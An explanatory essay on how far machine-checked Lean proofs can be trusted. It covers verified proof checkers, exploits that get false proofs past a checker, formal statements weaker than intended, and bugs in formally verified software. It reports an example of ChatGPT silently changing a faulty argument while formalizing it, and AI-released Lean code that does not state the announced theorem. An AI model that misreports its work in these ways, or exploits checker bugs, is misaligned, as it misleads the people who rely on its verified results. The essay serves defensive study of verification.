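A verified checker is a program that someone has proved to accept only valid proofs. Jared Davis's Milawa, from around 2009, starts with a very simple checker and uses it to verify a more capable one, which then verifies the next. Davis and Magnus Myreen later proved Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it. Paulson calls Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, the ultimate choice for people whose main concern is soundness. Its developers compiled it with CakeML, a compiler with its own correctness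 proof. Neither system can check Lean proofs, because their logics differ from Lean's.

Breitner began on 30 July 2026 with a Lean checker that would justify each step. Whenever it simplified one expression to another, it would also prove that both stood for the same object in set theory. With Claude writing the code, he got it to handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow because it had to carry the justifications around and repeat checks to construct them. Its successor, con-leche, relies instead on a proof about the program itself, which avoids this extra work at every run. De Moura announced con-leche as part of Lean on 15 October.

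Con-leche is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. The exact meaning of "consistent" here depends on the checker's environment, which is the full list of axioms, definitions and theorems it has accepted. A model of the environment interprets each type as a set and each expression as a member of its type's set. Expressions that the checker treats as equal must stand for the same member. A proposition is a type whose members are its proofs, so a true proposition becomes a set with one member and False becomes the empty set.

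The theorem is that every environment con-leche accepts has a model of this kind. If con-leche accepted a proof of False, the model would have to interpret that proof as a member of the empty set, which has no members. So con-leche, as defined in Lean, never accepts one. The theorem covers every part of Lean's logic that con-leche supports, including nested inductive types and proof irrelevance. It therefore rules out both programming mistakes in the checking algorithm and contradictions among the supported rules.

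Anthropic's Claude models wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's heavy supervision. An AI system can write a proof that is supposed to stop AI systems from cheating, because here too readers need to trust only the program that checked the proof, not its author.

The proof does not make con-leche slow. According to de Moura, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel on Mathlib and checks the whole library in about 100 seconds on eight threads. Speed matters because people tend to skip a check that takes all night.

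Lean4lean is a longer-running attempt to verify a kernel. Carneiro designed it to do the same things in the same order as the official C++ kernel, so a proof about lean4lean would also be strong evidence about the official code, though the similarity makes lean4lean a poor independent checker. His paper reports proofs for the four functions at the centre of the type checker. The verification is unfinished for inductive types and for the step that adds new declarations, which every use of the kernel requires.

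Even the unfinished proof exposed a soundness bug. Lean stores with each expression a compact summary of facts about it, including whether it contains variables. Carneiro could not prove that the summary was always right, and worked backwards to find out why. If a prover wrapped a variable in about 17 million layers of a harmless operation, the summary overflowed. The code reported an error but continued with a value of zero, which wrongly recorded that the expression had no variables. A prover could then derive that two different universe levels were equal. Comparing the two kernels' results would probably not have revealed the bug, since both relied on the same summaries.

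Carneiro also reports an error in a technical lemma in his earlier work on Lean's type theory. Two results he had published as theorems are now conjectures. Other arguments still support the consistency of the logic, but the verification of lean4lean depends on some form of those two results. In October, de Moura expected the verification to be complete within a few months. On 3 December, Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had finished the theory in work not yet published.

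### The Riemann hypothesis

Con-leche had its first big test five weeks after its release. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written Lean proof, 17 million lines long, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. Andrew Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported the results of the checks as they came in.

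The exported proof filled 61.6 gigabytes. Con-leche accepted all of its roughly 1.5 million declarations in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda accepted it in just under 28 minutes on 80 threads. The official kernel had already accepted the compiled files one module at a time. It checks an export on a single thread, however, and was still checking this one when Sutherland last updated the page that evening. Lean4lean accepted all 175,187 modules, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on the number of steps.

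The versions of con-leche and con-ron (a related checker, described below) that came with Lean 4.36.0 declined the proof because they didn't support one of its inductive types. Giving no verdict is the right way for a checker to fail. Sutherland used a newer version of con-leche that did support the type.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof. By then con-ron and several checkers written by other people in various programming languages had also accepted it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same export. A proof that exploited a kernel bug would have had to pass all these checkers, including two whose checking algorithm has been proved to accept only valid proofs.

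### What the proof leaves out

Con-leche's proof is about functions as Lean's logic defines them, but the computer runs machine code that Lean's compiler produced from those functions. The bug behind Trail of Bits' short "proof" of Fermat's theorem was a mismatch between the logical definition of a text-slicing function and its compiled code. A theorem proved about that function would have been valid but would not have held for the compiled program.

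An extra axiom exposed the problem with the Trail of Bits proof. If the same kind of mismatch affected a function inside con-leche, customers would get no such warning, because the fault would be in the checker and the list of axioms covers only the proof being checked.

Breitner built con-ron to reduce this risk. He used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, then used the tool Aeneas to prove that the Rust version follows con-leche's checking algorithm. Con-ron uses a different compiler and runtime. De Moura argues that a bug in Lean's compiler, runtime or library for large numbers is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's. To get a false proof past both checkers, a prover would therefore need two separate faults in ordinary software and one proof that triggers both. This protection is weaker than the guarantee for Milawa or Candle, which extends to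 the machine code, but it is available now for Lean. De Moura also wants to verify parts of Lean's compiler.

The number library belongs on that list. Lean's kernel replaces 15 basic functions on natural numbers, such as addition and division, with fast routines. Lean4lean checks that the definition of addition satisfies a + 0 = a and a + (n + 1) = (a + n) + 1, which by induction determines the sum of any two numbers, and so what the fast routine should return. We still have to trust the library to return that sum for numbers thousands of digits long.

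Every checker also depends on its hardware working correctly. A memory error could in principle turn a rejection into an acceptance, though it would have to recur on many machines to affect a proof like Alpöge's.

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean can't prove its own consistency, so con-leche's proof also assumes that a certain set theory is consistent. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) describes the theory that matches Lean in strength. It consists of the usual axioms, known as ZFC, plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the ordinary operations on sets. The paper proves that Lean and this theory can prove exactly the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A contradiction in the theory would undermine Lean, but finding one would be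 among the great discoveries in logic, and a prover has easier ways to get past a check.

The last dependency is circular, because the proof that con-leche is consistent was checked by the official kernel, which has a record of soundness bugs. If that proof relied on an unknown bug, con-leche's guarantee would be worthless. But a customer can export the proof and check it with nanoda or another kernel that shares no code with the official one. Any exploit would also have to be in the proof already, and Breitner supervised that proof and anyone can inspect its source. I think a fault in the compiler or runtime is more likely.

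### Proofs of a billion lines

All these defences assume that people have the hardware to run them. Xena describes an attempt to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that ran out of memory. It succeeded only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. One Lean repository, for the general Courtade–Kumar theorem, has already passed 50 million lines, and de Moura has seen proposals for libraries of more than a billion. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions a project whose founder asks people to imagine the next trillion.

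Con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory to check the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof. If time and memory grew in proportion, checking a billion lines would take a little over three hours on the same 64 threads, which is tolerable, but it would need about 3 terabytes of memory. The export would be even larger.

De Moura accepts that the current method for external kernels won't scale this far. The Lean team is working on a more compact export format and on incremental checking, in which an external checker would process only what has changed since its last run. Until those exist, the largest proofs will be the hardest to check with several kernels, and they are also where an exploit is easiest to hide.

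### How far can a patch undo the damage?

Developers can repair a checker quickly once they know what is wrong. The fix for the Collatz bug took an hour. Trail of Bits waited about three hours for the Lean team to merge a repair for the memory-safety part of the bug it reported, and five days for the compiled code to match the definition. Users then have to install the repair, and a delay there can matter, as it did when a week-old version of nanoda accepted the Collatz file.

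After a repair, people can recheck old proofs, provided they kept them in a usable form. Source files are poorly suited to this because definitions and theorems written for one version of Lean might break in the next (Computational Complexity, 2026). Exports seem to last better. Sutherland gives instructions for using Lean 4.36.0 to check an export made with version 4.33.1, whereas the lean4lean that came with 4.36.0 couldn't read the older version's compiled files. A company that relies on a proof should therefore keep the export. Being able to recheck proofs is also a good reason to store them despite their bulk, which Paulson dislikes.

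If a theorem fails the recheck, mathematicians can withdraw it and trace which later results used it. Products that rely on a faulty proof are harder to correct. In an advisory on the Collatz bug (Openwall, 2026), Brossard warns that systems built on Lean-verified files from untrusted sources may inherit unsound results, much as software inherits a compromised component from a supplier.

Suppose the warehouse company had certified its robot in June 2026 with a proof that exploited the Collatz bug. In August it could have rechecked the certificate, seen it fail and taken the robot off the floor, but this would not have undone any injuries the robot had caused in the meantime. The company would also have needed a record of which robots depended on which proofs, and a way to stop all the affected robots.

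If an AI system controls something people can switch off, a checker bug can therefore largely be patched, though the patch won't undo any harm already done. Patching helps much less when the first use can't be reversed, as when a company publishes a model's weights and strangers copy them, so the checking has to be right before release. Running con-leche, con-ron and an up-to-date nanoda on the exported proof beforehand takes little compute for a proof of ordinary size. To get a false proof accepted, a prover would then need to have found bugs in all three that nobody else had reported.

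## How often does a machine-checked mathematical statement differ from what was meant?

If a formal statement is weaker than the customer thinks, running more checkers on its proof won't help. Formal statements should be easiest to get right in mathematics, because specialists usually agree on exactly what a conjecture means before anyone writes it in Lean. Safety specifications rarely start from such an agreed meaning, so error rates in mathematics are probably at the low end of what to expect elsewhere.

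### Too strong or too weak

Fermat's Last Theorem says that if a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Xena gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, but no proof of it can pass a sound checker.

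Goldbach's conjecture, in the form used here, holds that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately weakened it. Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0. In place of p + q = n, the weakened version requires only that

(p + q) − n = 0,

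which under this subtraction is true whenever p + q is at most n. The primes 3 and 3 therefore work for every n. Comparator's online version ran six kernel checks on the proof, and all six accepted it, correctly, because the proof does establish the formal statement. But for n = 20 the proof offers 3 + 3. Karazoupis tested the pair on 999,998 even numbers, and its sum was wrong for every one except 6.

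Let M be the intended statement and F the formal one. F is too strong if it implies M but M doesn't imply F. If F is then false, attempts to prove it fail and somebody looks into why. If F is true, its proof also proves M. F is too weak if M implies F but F doesn't imply M. A proof of F then leaves M open and tends to hide the problem. Trying to prove a formal statement is therefore more likely to reveal that it is too strong than that it is too weak.

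An extra hypothesis makes a theorem weaker because the theorem then covers fewer cases, though people easily mistake the result for a stronger statement. If the hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem covers no cases and has a trivial proof.

When a prover disproves a statement, the test has to apply to the negation, because that is what it proved. For example, a prover could disprove Xena's version of Fermat's theorem in one line by setting a, b and c to zero, and a careless reader might conclude that Fermat was wrong.

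One faulty definition can cause either error. An early entry in a Google DeepMind collection, described below, defined a polynomial with odd coefficients as one whose coefficient of xⁱ is odd for every i. No polynomial qualified, because every coefficient above a polynomial's degree is zero, and zero is even. Under this definition, a theorem that such a polynomial exists would be false, and a theorem about all such polynomials would be vacuously true.

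### Faults in the benchmarks

Developers test AI provers on benchmarks, which are collections of problems translated into Lean. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five benchmarks: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Including different versions of these benchmarks, the audit covered 13 datasets and 10,318 problems.

Their main tool was a set of programs that look for known traps. Lean gives every arithmetic operation a value, so 2/0 is 0 and the square root of −1 is 0. For each division, one of the programs tries to prove from the hypotheses that the denominator can't be zero, and reports a finding if it fails. Other programs search for counterexamples and for hypotheses that can't all be true.

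The audit produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings about something that might be wrong, and many recur because the datasets overlap, so dividing 4,833 by 10,318 doesn't give an error rate. Of these findings, 398 have a machine-checked certificate of the fault. FormalMath has 141 of these in 5,560 problems, or about one for every 40. The original ProofNet has 5 in 371 problems, and a version that people later corrected has 1. ProverBench has 208 in 325 problems, but 199 of those are axioms that a solver might simply cite, which is a fault more in how the files were written than in the mathematics.

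A certificate can show that a statement is false or that its hypotheses contradict each other. For example, one CombiBench problem required N to be the smallest period of a sequence, written as "no number below N is a period". The formal definition always counts 0 as a period, so nothing satisfied the hypotheses and the theorem was vacuously true. A statement that leaves out half of the original question can't get such a certificate, because it is still sound mathematics. The certified count therefore excludes most statements that are weaker than intended.

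Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for mismatches by giving language models both the original problem and its Lean version. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Deciding whether a difference matters requires mathematical reasoning, and the researchers seem to have misjudged one case. They list a linear algebra exercise as faulty because the Lean version doesn't require the space to be finite-dimensional. But Lean assumes the axiom of choice, which implies that every subspace has a complement. The result is therefore true without that condition, and the Lean version is a harmless generalization.

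The audit also found that errors making a statement unprovable lowered AI provers' scores, while errors weakening a statement raised them. Two provers solved none of 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable. After the faults were corrected, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet's weakened statements, the provers' pass rates fell after the statements were repaired.

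### Measured error rates

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of 7,559 Lean statements, including 1,642 open problems. Contributors have fixed 291 wrong statements in it. In 140 cases, whoever wrote the Lean statement had misrepresented the original, for instance by omitting a hypothesis. In 103, the writer had overlooked how Lean treats something, such as the number 0, and 9 were syntax mistakes. In the other 39, about 13%, the source itself was vague or wrong.

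An audit of a fixed sample of 100 statements found 14 that didn't match their source. Seven had minor changes that left the problem at least as hard, four were unprovable, and three were too weak. Reviewers who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics check every contribution to the collection, so expert reviewers missed these errors. The sample contains some simple test statements, and the paper treats 14% as a lower bound.

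The proportion of weak statements rises once a prover has been at work. A perfect prover would prove the 96 provable statements in the sample, and 3 of its 96 theorems would be weaker than intended. A less capable prover might manage only 40, and since weak statements are often easier, all 3 could be among them. In that case 7.5% of the accepted theorems would mislead. (The 40 is hypothetical, though several systems in the paper scored close to it.)

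Error rates are much higher where AI systems translate whole textbooks and nobody reviews each statement. In *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026) compared three such projects with their source textbooks. They asked a language model whether each Lean statement implied the textbook's, and vice versa. They usually counted a Lean statement as divergent if it didn't imply the original, so their test is close to the definition of "too weak" above.

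The researchers classed 42% of the 95 statements in their own project, on numerical methods for differential equations, as divergent, compared with 18% of the 1,438 in RepoProver, a combinatorics project. The rate was 25% in a third project, M2F, but that figure is less informative because the English text for all but 30 of its statements was M2F's own description of the Lean code. The researchers suggest that RepoProver did better because Mathlib already covers more of its subject.

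In most of the divergences described, the formal version is weaker than what was meant, as in these three examples, all of which Lean accepted. One textbook definition introduces three quantities, but the Lean version defines only one. One theorem has an extra assumption about the size of a matrix. Another theorem concerns n × n matrices for every n, but the AI system proved it only for n from 1 to 7, with a separate proof for each.

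Two of the researchers regraded 20 of the model's verdicts. They agreed with all ten passes and with eight of the ten findings of divergence. If the same proportions held for all the verdicts, the 42% divergence rate would fall to about a third. Ten verdicts are weak evidence for a correction, but the corrected rate would still be far above the rate for reviewed statements.

In *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models write Lean theorem statements for existing projects. One model's statements compiled 78% of the time, but only 29% matched the project's own version. The highest match rate for any model was 39%. These figures need careful interpretation because the models were fairly small open models with a single attempt and no access to the compiler, and the researchers had chosen passages where the Lean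 was known to depart from the paper. A stronger model that could revise its work would probably do better.

In the same study, researchers recorded 1,160 places where a Lean project differed from its source and sorted them into 17 types. The most common type was a proof written out in more detail. They labelled 53 of the differences as corrections of the source and only 11 as misformalizations, though they had already discarded projects with serious errors.

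For mathematics, the best available figure for weak statements after expert review is roughly 3 in 100, from a single small audit. For AI translations without such review, the figure is between one in six and two in five based on direct counts, with some allowance for false alarms. By contrast, nobody has yet identified a theorem that people relied on and that depended on a soundness bug.

### Lean code that proves a different theorem

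Many AI-written proofs now come with Lean code, but the code doesn't always state the theorem that the paper announces. Xena examined the 290 theorems with Lean code in OpenAI's October 2026 release and found that for about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had claimed only that the code went with the paper, but readers can easily assume that it proves the main result. Xena's impression is that OpenAI published while some formalizations were incomplete.

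One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which is an impressive result but not the conjecture. A user of the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026), believes the code for a paper on the homotopy hypothesis has the same gap.

Each Lean theorem may be exactly what its author intended, so these aren't formalization errors. But someone who trusts the paper because "it was checked in Lean" is in the same position as the customer with a weak specification. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Xena reported in November that systematic checks had still not been done, but expected them to succeed.

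The gap can also be harmless. In December 2026 OpenAI released six papers and a Lean proof aimed at disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. A counterexample is a space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, while the six papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many. One is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the broader claims depend on the written proofs.

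### A different proof of the right theorem

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can become infinite in finite time under a suitable external force. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't contain the same argument.

One difference is in a step that solves the equation Nφ = F for φ, where N measures change in one fixed direction on a two-dimensional torus. OpenAI's paper claims that controlling m + 4 derivatives of F is enough to control m derivatives of φ, but the Lean version requires controlling m + 5.

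The Fourier series shows why. It expresses F as a sum of waves, each with a frequency k. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of its waves falls off like |k| to the power −(m + 4). Taking m derivatives of the solution raises that power by m, and undoing N raises it by one more. The result is |k|⁻³, whose sum over all frequencies in two dimensions is finite because the power is below −2. The Lean proof uses one more derivative and gets |k|⁻⁴, which is a faster falloff than the sum requires. Since F is smooth, it has enough derivatives for either version.

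The other difference is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which OpenAI uses to show that two solutions are the same. The Lean code proves a different bound by a different method, and neither bound obviously implies the other.

Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code doesn't establish that the written proof is correct, though they accept that it shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the paper is wrong. As a demonstration, they gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to put the argument into Lean, ChatGPT used the right factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof. A training or search process that rewards only a compiled proof gives the model no incentive to preserve the original argument, including its mistakes.

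This objection stands, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a reply. It doesn't weaken the final theorem, but it matters to an engineer who uses the paper's m + 4 bound elsewhere, because Lean never checked that bound.

There is also good evidence that the final theorem is stated correctly. OpenAI took the statement from *Formal Conjectures*, where other people had already written it, and changed only such things as imports and notation. The statement corresponds to two of the four alternatives in the official description of the Millennium Prize Problem.

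Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops), which no algorithm can solve. So no program can translate all mathematical writing faithfully. But this is a worst-case result, and people can still check whether a particular theorem has the right statement.

### The dispute over the Connes conjecture

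An infinite group is called ICC if every element except the identity has infinitely many conjugates. The Connes rigidity conjecture concerns ICC groups that also have property (T). From any such group one can build an algebraic object called a von Neumann algebra, and the conjecture was that different groups always give different algebras. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample, with 37,000 lines of Lean.

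J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas objected a day later. 梦晨 (2026) reports in *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that Nielsen traced the construction through the code and argued that one of the two groups is not ICC and does not have property (T). Nielsen also wrote the objections in Lean. The abstract, which theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted in September, ends "The conjecture remains open."

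OpenAI's Lean theorem includes the claim that both groups meet the conditions. If Lean is consistent, OpenAI's proof and Nielsen's can't be about the same group and use the same definitions. Nielsen offered three possible explanations: the code defines property (T) incorrectly, its proof covers only part of the group, or its group differs from the one in OpenAI's written description.

These explanations would have very different consequences. A wrong definition of property (T) would invalidate the disproof. If the code used a different group from the one in the written description, the disproof would still be valid and only the description would need correcting. If the proof covered only part of the group, the fault would again have to be in a definition or in the statement, because a kernel wouldn't accept a proof about part of a group as a proof about the whole. Nielsen didn't establish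 which explanation was right, and hadn't independently checked whether the second group was ICC.

No one seems to have replied to Nielsen directly, but there is now evidence against the claim that the conjecture is still open. MathWorld's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* now describes the conjecture as disproved by OpenAI, with an infinite family of groups that share one algebra. A manuscript on Anthropic's website, *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*, also gives an explicit counterexample, built from 4 × 4 matrices of whole numbers. Neither source establishes whether every definition in OpenAI's original code was right. A short list of those definitions, checked by a specialist, would have answered Nielsen more directly than another proof.

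### When the definitions run to thousands of lines

For some theorems, even a specialist would need weeks to check the statement. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the finite groups that can't be broken down into smaller ones. It includes several infinite families and 26 "sporadic" groups, most of which Mathlib doesn't yet define. Axiom Math's AI system proved a statement of the classification in October 2026, and the file containing that statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean. Xena puts the definitions that give the statement its meaning at about 5,600 lines, and reports having met no one who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups.

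Xena considers the proof itself by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list. If a wrong definition had replaced one sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing, the theorem would be false, and no proof could pass the checker. But if a definition were so loose that it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and the proof would still pass. The proof is therefore good evidence that nothing is missing from the list, but weak evidence that the list contains nothing extra.

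Until someone proves or disproves an open conjecture, readers have to rely on inspecting and testing the code behind its formal statement. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib.

Problems can also come from the sources being formalized. *FormaTheoria* (2026), which describes another project on the simple groups, notes that different books and papers sometimes use the same name for different objects, so two Lean files can each be faithful to their source and still be incompatible. Some statements in the sources are also false or missing conditions, and an exact translation would preserve those errors.

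### What it costs to check a statement

**Human reading** is the most direct remedy, but the readers must know both Lean and the subject, and they can still miss an error as small as a misplaced bracket. One entry in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to express the question of whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, but a bracket in the wrong place made it take the upper limit of the claim "f(n)/n is infinite" instead. Reading also becomes less practical as the definitions grow, which is why almost nobody has checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, although most people could check the statement of Fermat's theorem.

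Authors can make the reader's job easier with **test lemmas**, small theorems that should hold if a definition is right. A lemma that 1 + x has odd coefficients would have exposed the faulty definition of such polynomials. Testing whether 3 and 3 satisfy the condition for n = 20 would have exposed the weakened Goldbach statement. Lean can prove many of these lemmas automatically, but people still have to think of them. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 test statements and 608 basic facts about its definitions, which together make up more than a third of the collection.

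The project also runs AI provers on its statements, trying to prove and to disprove them. A disproof of a widely believed result suggests that the formal statement is too strong. The statement may be too weak if a proof comes too easily. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite Erdős problem 124, where an AI prover's simple solution revealed that the formulation was weaker than Paul Erdős had intended. Running a prover this way can cost up to $100 per problem. Easy proofs are also becoming a less reliable sign of a weak statement as AI systems solve more famous problems.

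**Independent restatement** protects against one author's mistakes. Rute argues that a challenge file is useful even without comparator because it fixes the formal target for everyone. Statements already in *Formal Conjectures* served this purpose for counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture, a solution of the Hopf problem, and Navier–Stokes. In a more demanding method, two people formalize the same problem separately and then prove the two versions equivalent, so any remaining error must be in both versions. This method roughly doubles the work of writing the statement, and the proof of equivalence may be substantial. The method also fails if both people start from the same faulty source, although only 16 of the 291 errors fixed in *Formal Conjectures* came from a faulty source.

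AI can do this more cheaply. Meek and colleagues had one model translate the Lean back into English without seeing the textbook, then had a model from a different family compare the translation with the original. This method agreed with their direct comparison on 73% to 78% of statements. Such checks cost very little. In the benchmark audit, 552 judgements by GPT-5.2 cost $6.86. But people still have to sort the real errors from the false alarms.

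**Trusted libraries** reduce how much anyone has to read. If a statement uses only Mathlib's definitions, the reader can concentrate on the few new lines. Hales counts over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, written by more than 700 contributors. People have also had more chances to find mistakes in definitions that support many known theorems. The main drawback is delay, because human experts review each addition. *Formal Conjectures* keeps 251 files of material that Mathlib doesn't yet have, partly to avoid waiting for that review and for the next monthly release.

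A correct library definition can still be the wrong one for a particular statement. One author in *Formal Conjectures* used Mathlib's general notion of a partition to express that certain pieces of a group cover the whole group. For subgroups, that notion requires only that the pieces generate the group, which is a weaker condition than covering it. The author had to know what the definition meant for subgroups to see that it didn't fit.

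## What went wrong in software that had been formally verified?

A theorem about a program is useful only if the program has the proven behavior on a real computer. So the proof needs a specification and also a world model, which is a set of assumptions about the operating system, network, disk and processor. This model is easier to get right than a model of a warehouse floor, because engineers designed and documented these components. Verified software has still failed often enough for researchers to sort the failures by cause.

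### Wrong assumptions about the surroundings

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). Each system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, and its developers had proved that it follows a protocol for keeping the copies consistent. The researchers read the code and specifications, and tested the servers with duplicated packets, interrupted disk writes and spurious system errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for similar bugs in the others.

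"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reported 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven involved the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified program to the operating system. Two were in specifications, and three were in the tools that run the verifier. None were in the protocols, which are hard to implement. By comparison, bug reports for four mature unverified systems included 12 protocol bugs in one year.

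Many of the shim bugs came from plausible but false assumptions about the network or the disk. Verdi's server treated the result of one read from a network connection as a whole request, and crashed when only part of the request had arrived. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets, but their algorithm required a reliable network. A duplicated packet could make a server overwrite a newer update with an old one. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost the data.

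One of the eleven bugs crashed the server while it was running verified code. A recursive function in Verdi ran out of stack memory when it had to bring up to date a server that was more than 500,000 requests behind. The function's proof was correct, but it assumed unlimited memory.

All eleven shim bugs are world-model errors. The false assumptions mostly concerned a few hundred lines of code, so developers can test them directly. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components.

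An earlier study of compilers, *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011), found a similar pattern. The researchers wrote Csmith, a program that generates random C programs. Csmith compiles each program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the output. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid the 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined.

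The researchers reported more than 325 bugs in three years. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 of the bugs in CompCert.

CompCert's wrong-code bugs were in parts that nobody had proved. One arose because the formal description of a PowerPC instruction didn't limit a number to the 16 bits that the real instruction allows. The proved stages had far fewer problems. The Csmith study, quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), reports that CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. CompCert had none of the faults that the researchers had found in the optimising stages of every other compiler.

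The same thing happened in 2026 with a program that AI agents had both written and verified. Ten agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing and then decompressing any file under a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip that April. A Claude agent was given the code and standard tools for finding memory errors, with the theorems and documentation removed so that it would not know the code was verified. It ran the program about 105.8 million times on mutated inputs and found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but it did find two bugs nearby.

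The more serious bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime set aside 24 + n bytes, calculating the sum in 64-bit arithmetic. When n was 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wrapped round to 23, and the program could then read a file of any length into 23 bytes of memory. A crafted 156-byte ZIP file could trigger the bug. The theorem about compression had assumed a correct runtime, as every theorem about a compiled Lean program does.

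The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP headers. If a header listed a file size of several exabytes, the program would try to allocate that much memory and crash. This code was part of lean-zip, but no theorems covered it. Neither bug contradicted a proof.

### What the seL4 proofs assume

The developers of seL4 stated their assumptions more explicitly than most. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that keeps programs from interfering with each other. In 2009, after about 20 person-years of work, a team at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the kernel's C code does what an abstract specification requires.

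The proof assumed that the C compiler, the kernel's start-up code and its short passages of assembly language were correct, that the processor worked as documented, and that no device could write directly into the kernel's memory. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the compiled code matches the C code. They could not do the same for the hardware, because a proof has to start from some description of what the processor does.

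A later seL4 proof established that one program can't learn another's secrets through the contents of memory or registers that the kernel manages, but it didn't cover what a program could learn by measuring how long operations take. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, an attack that reads a kernel's memory on many Intel processors by timing accesses to other data. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for the affected processors, although every theorem was still valid for the processor that the proof described.

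### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Wrong assumptions can cause a crash that a tester notices. A weak specification may cause no visible trouble until somebody wants the missing property.

IronFleet was meant to execute each client's request exactly once. This matters for a request such as "add 1 to the counter", because networks may deliver a message twice. The code did remove duplicates, but the specification did not require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew, and that their definition of consistency did not include the requirement. They then added a comment to the source code. Specification errors are hard to count because, as in this case, whether something is an error can depend on what a customer expected.

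The error in Chapar was less debatable. Its developers had written an example in which someone uploads a photo and then posts a message announcing it. A check was supposed to confirm that anyone who could see the message could also see the photo. Instead, it tested whether the message was empty, and it could never fail because the program had just established that the message read "Uploaded".

The best-known case of this kind is the attack on Wi-Fi that Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published in 2017. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 researchers had proved by hand that the key stays secret and that each side verifies the other's identity, and the attack violated neither property.

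The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, and starts counting packets from the beginning. If the access point gets no reply, it sends the third message again. Many phones then installed the same key again and restarted the count. An attacker could force this by blocking the reply. The encryption combines each packet with a stream of bits that depends only on the key and the count, so two packets with the same count use the same stream K:

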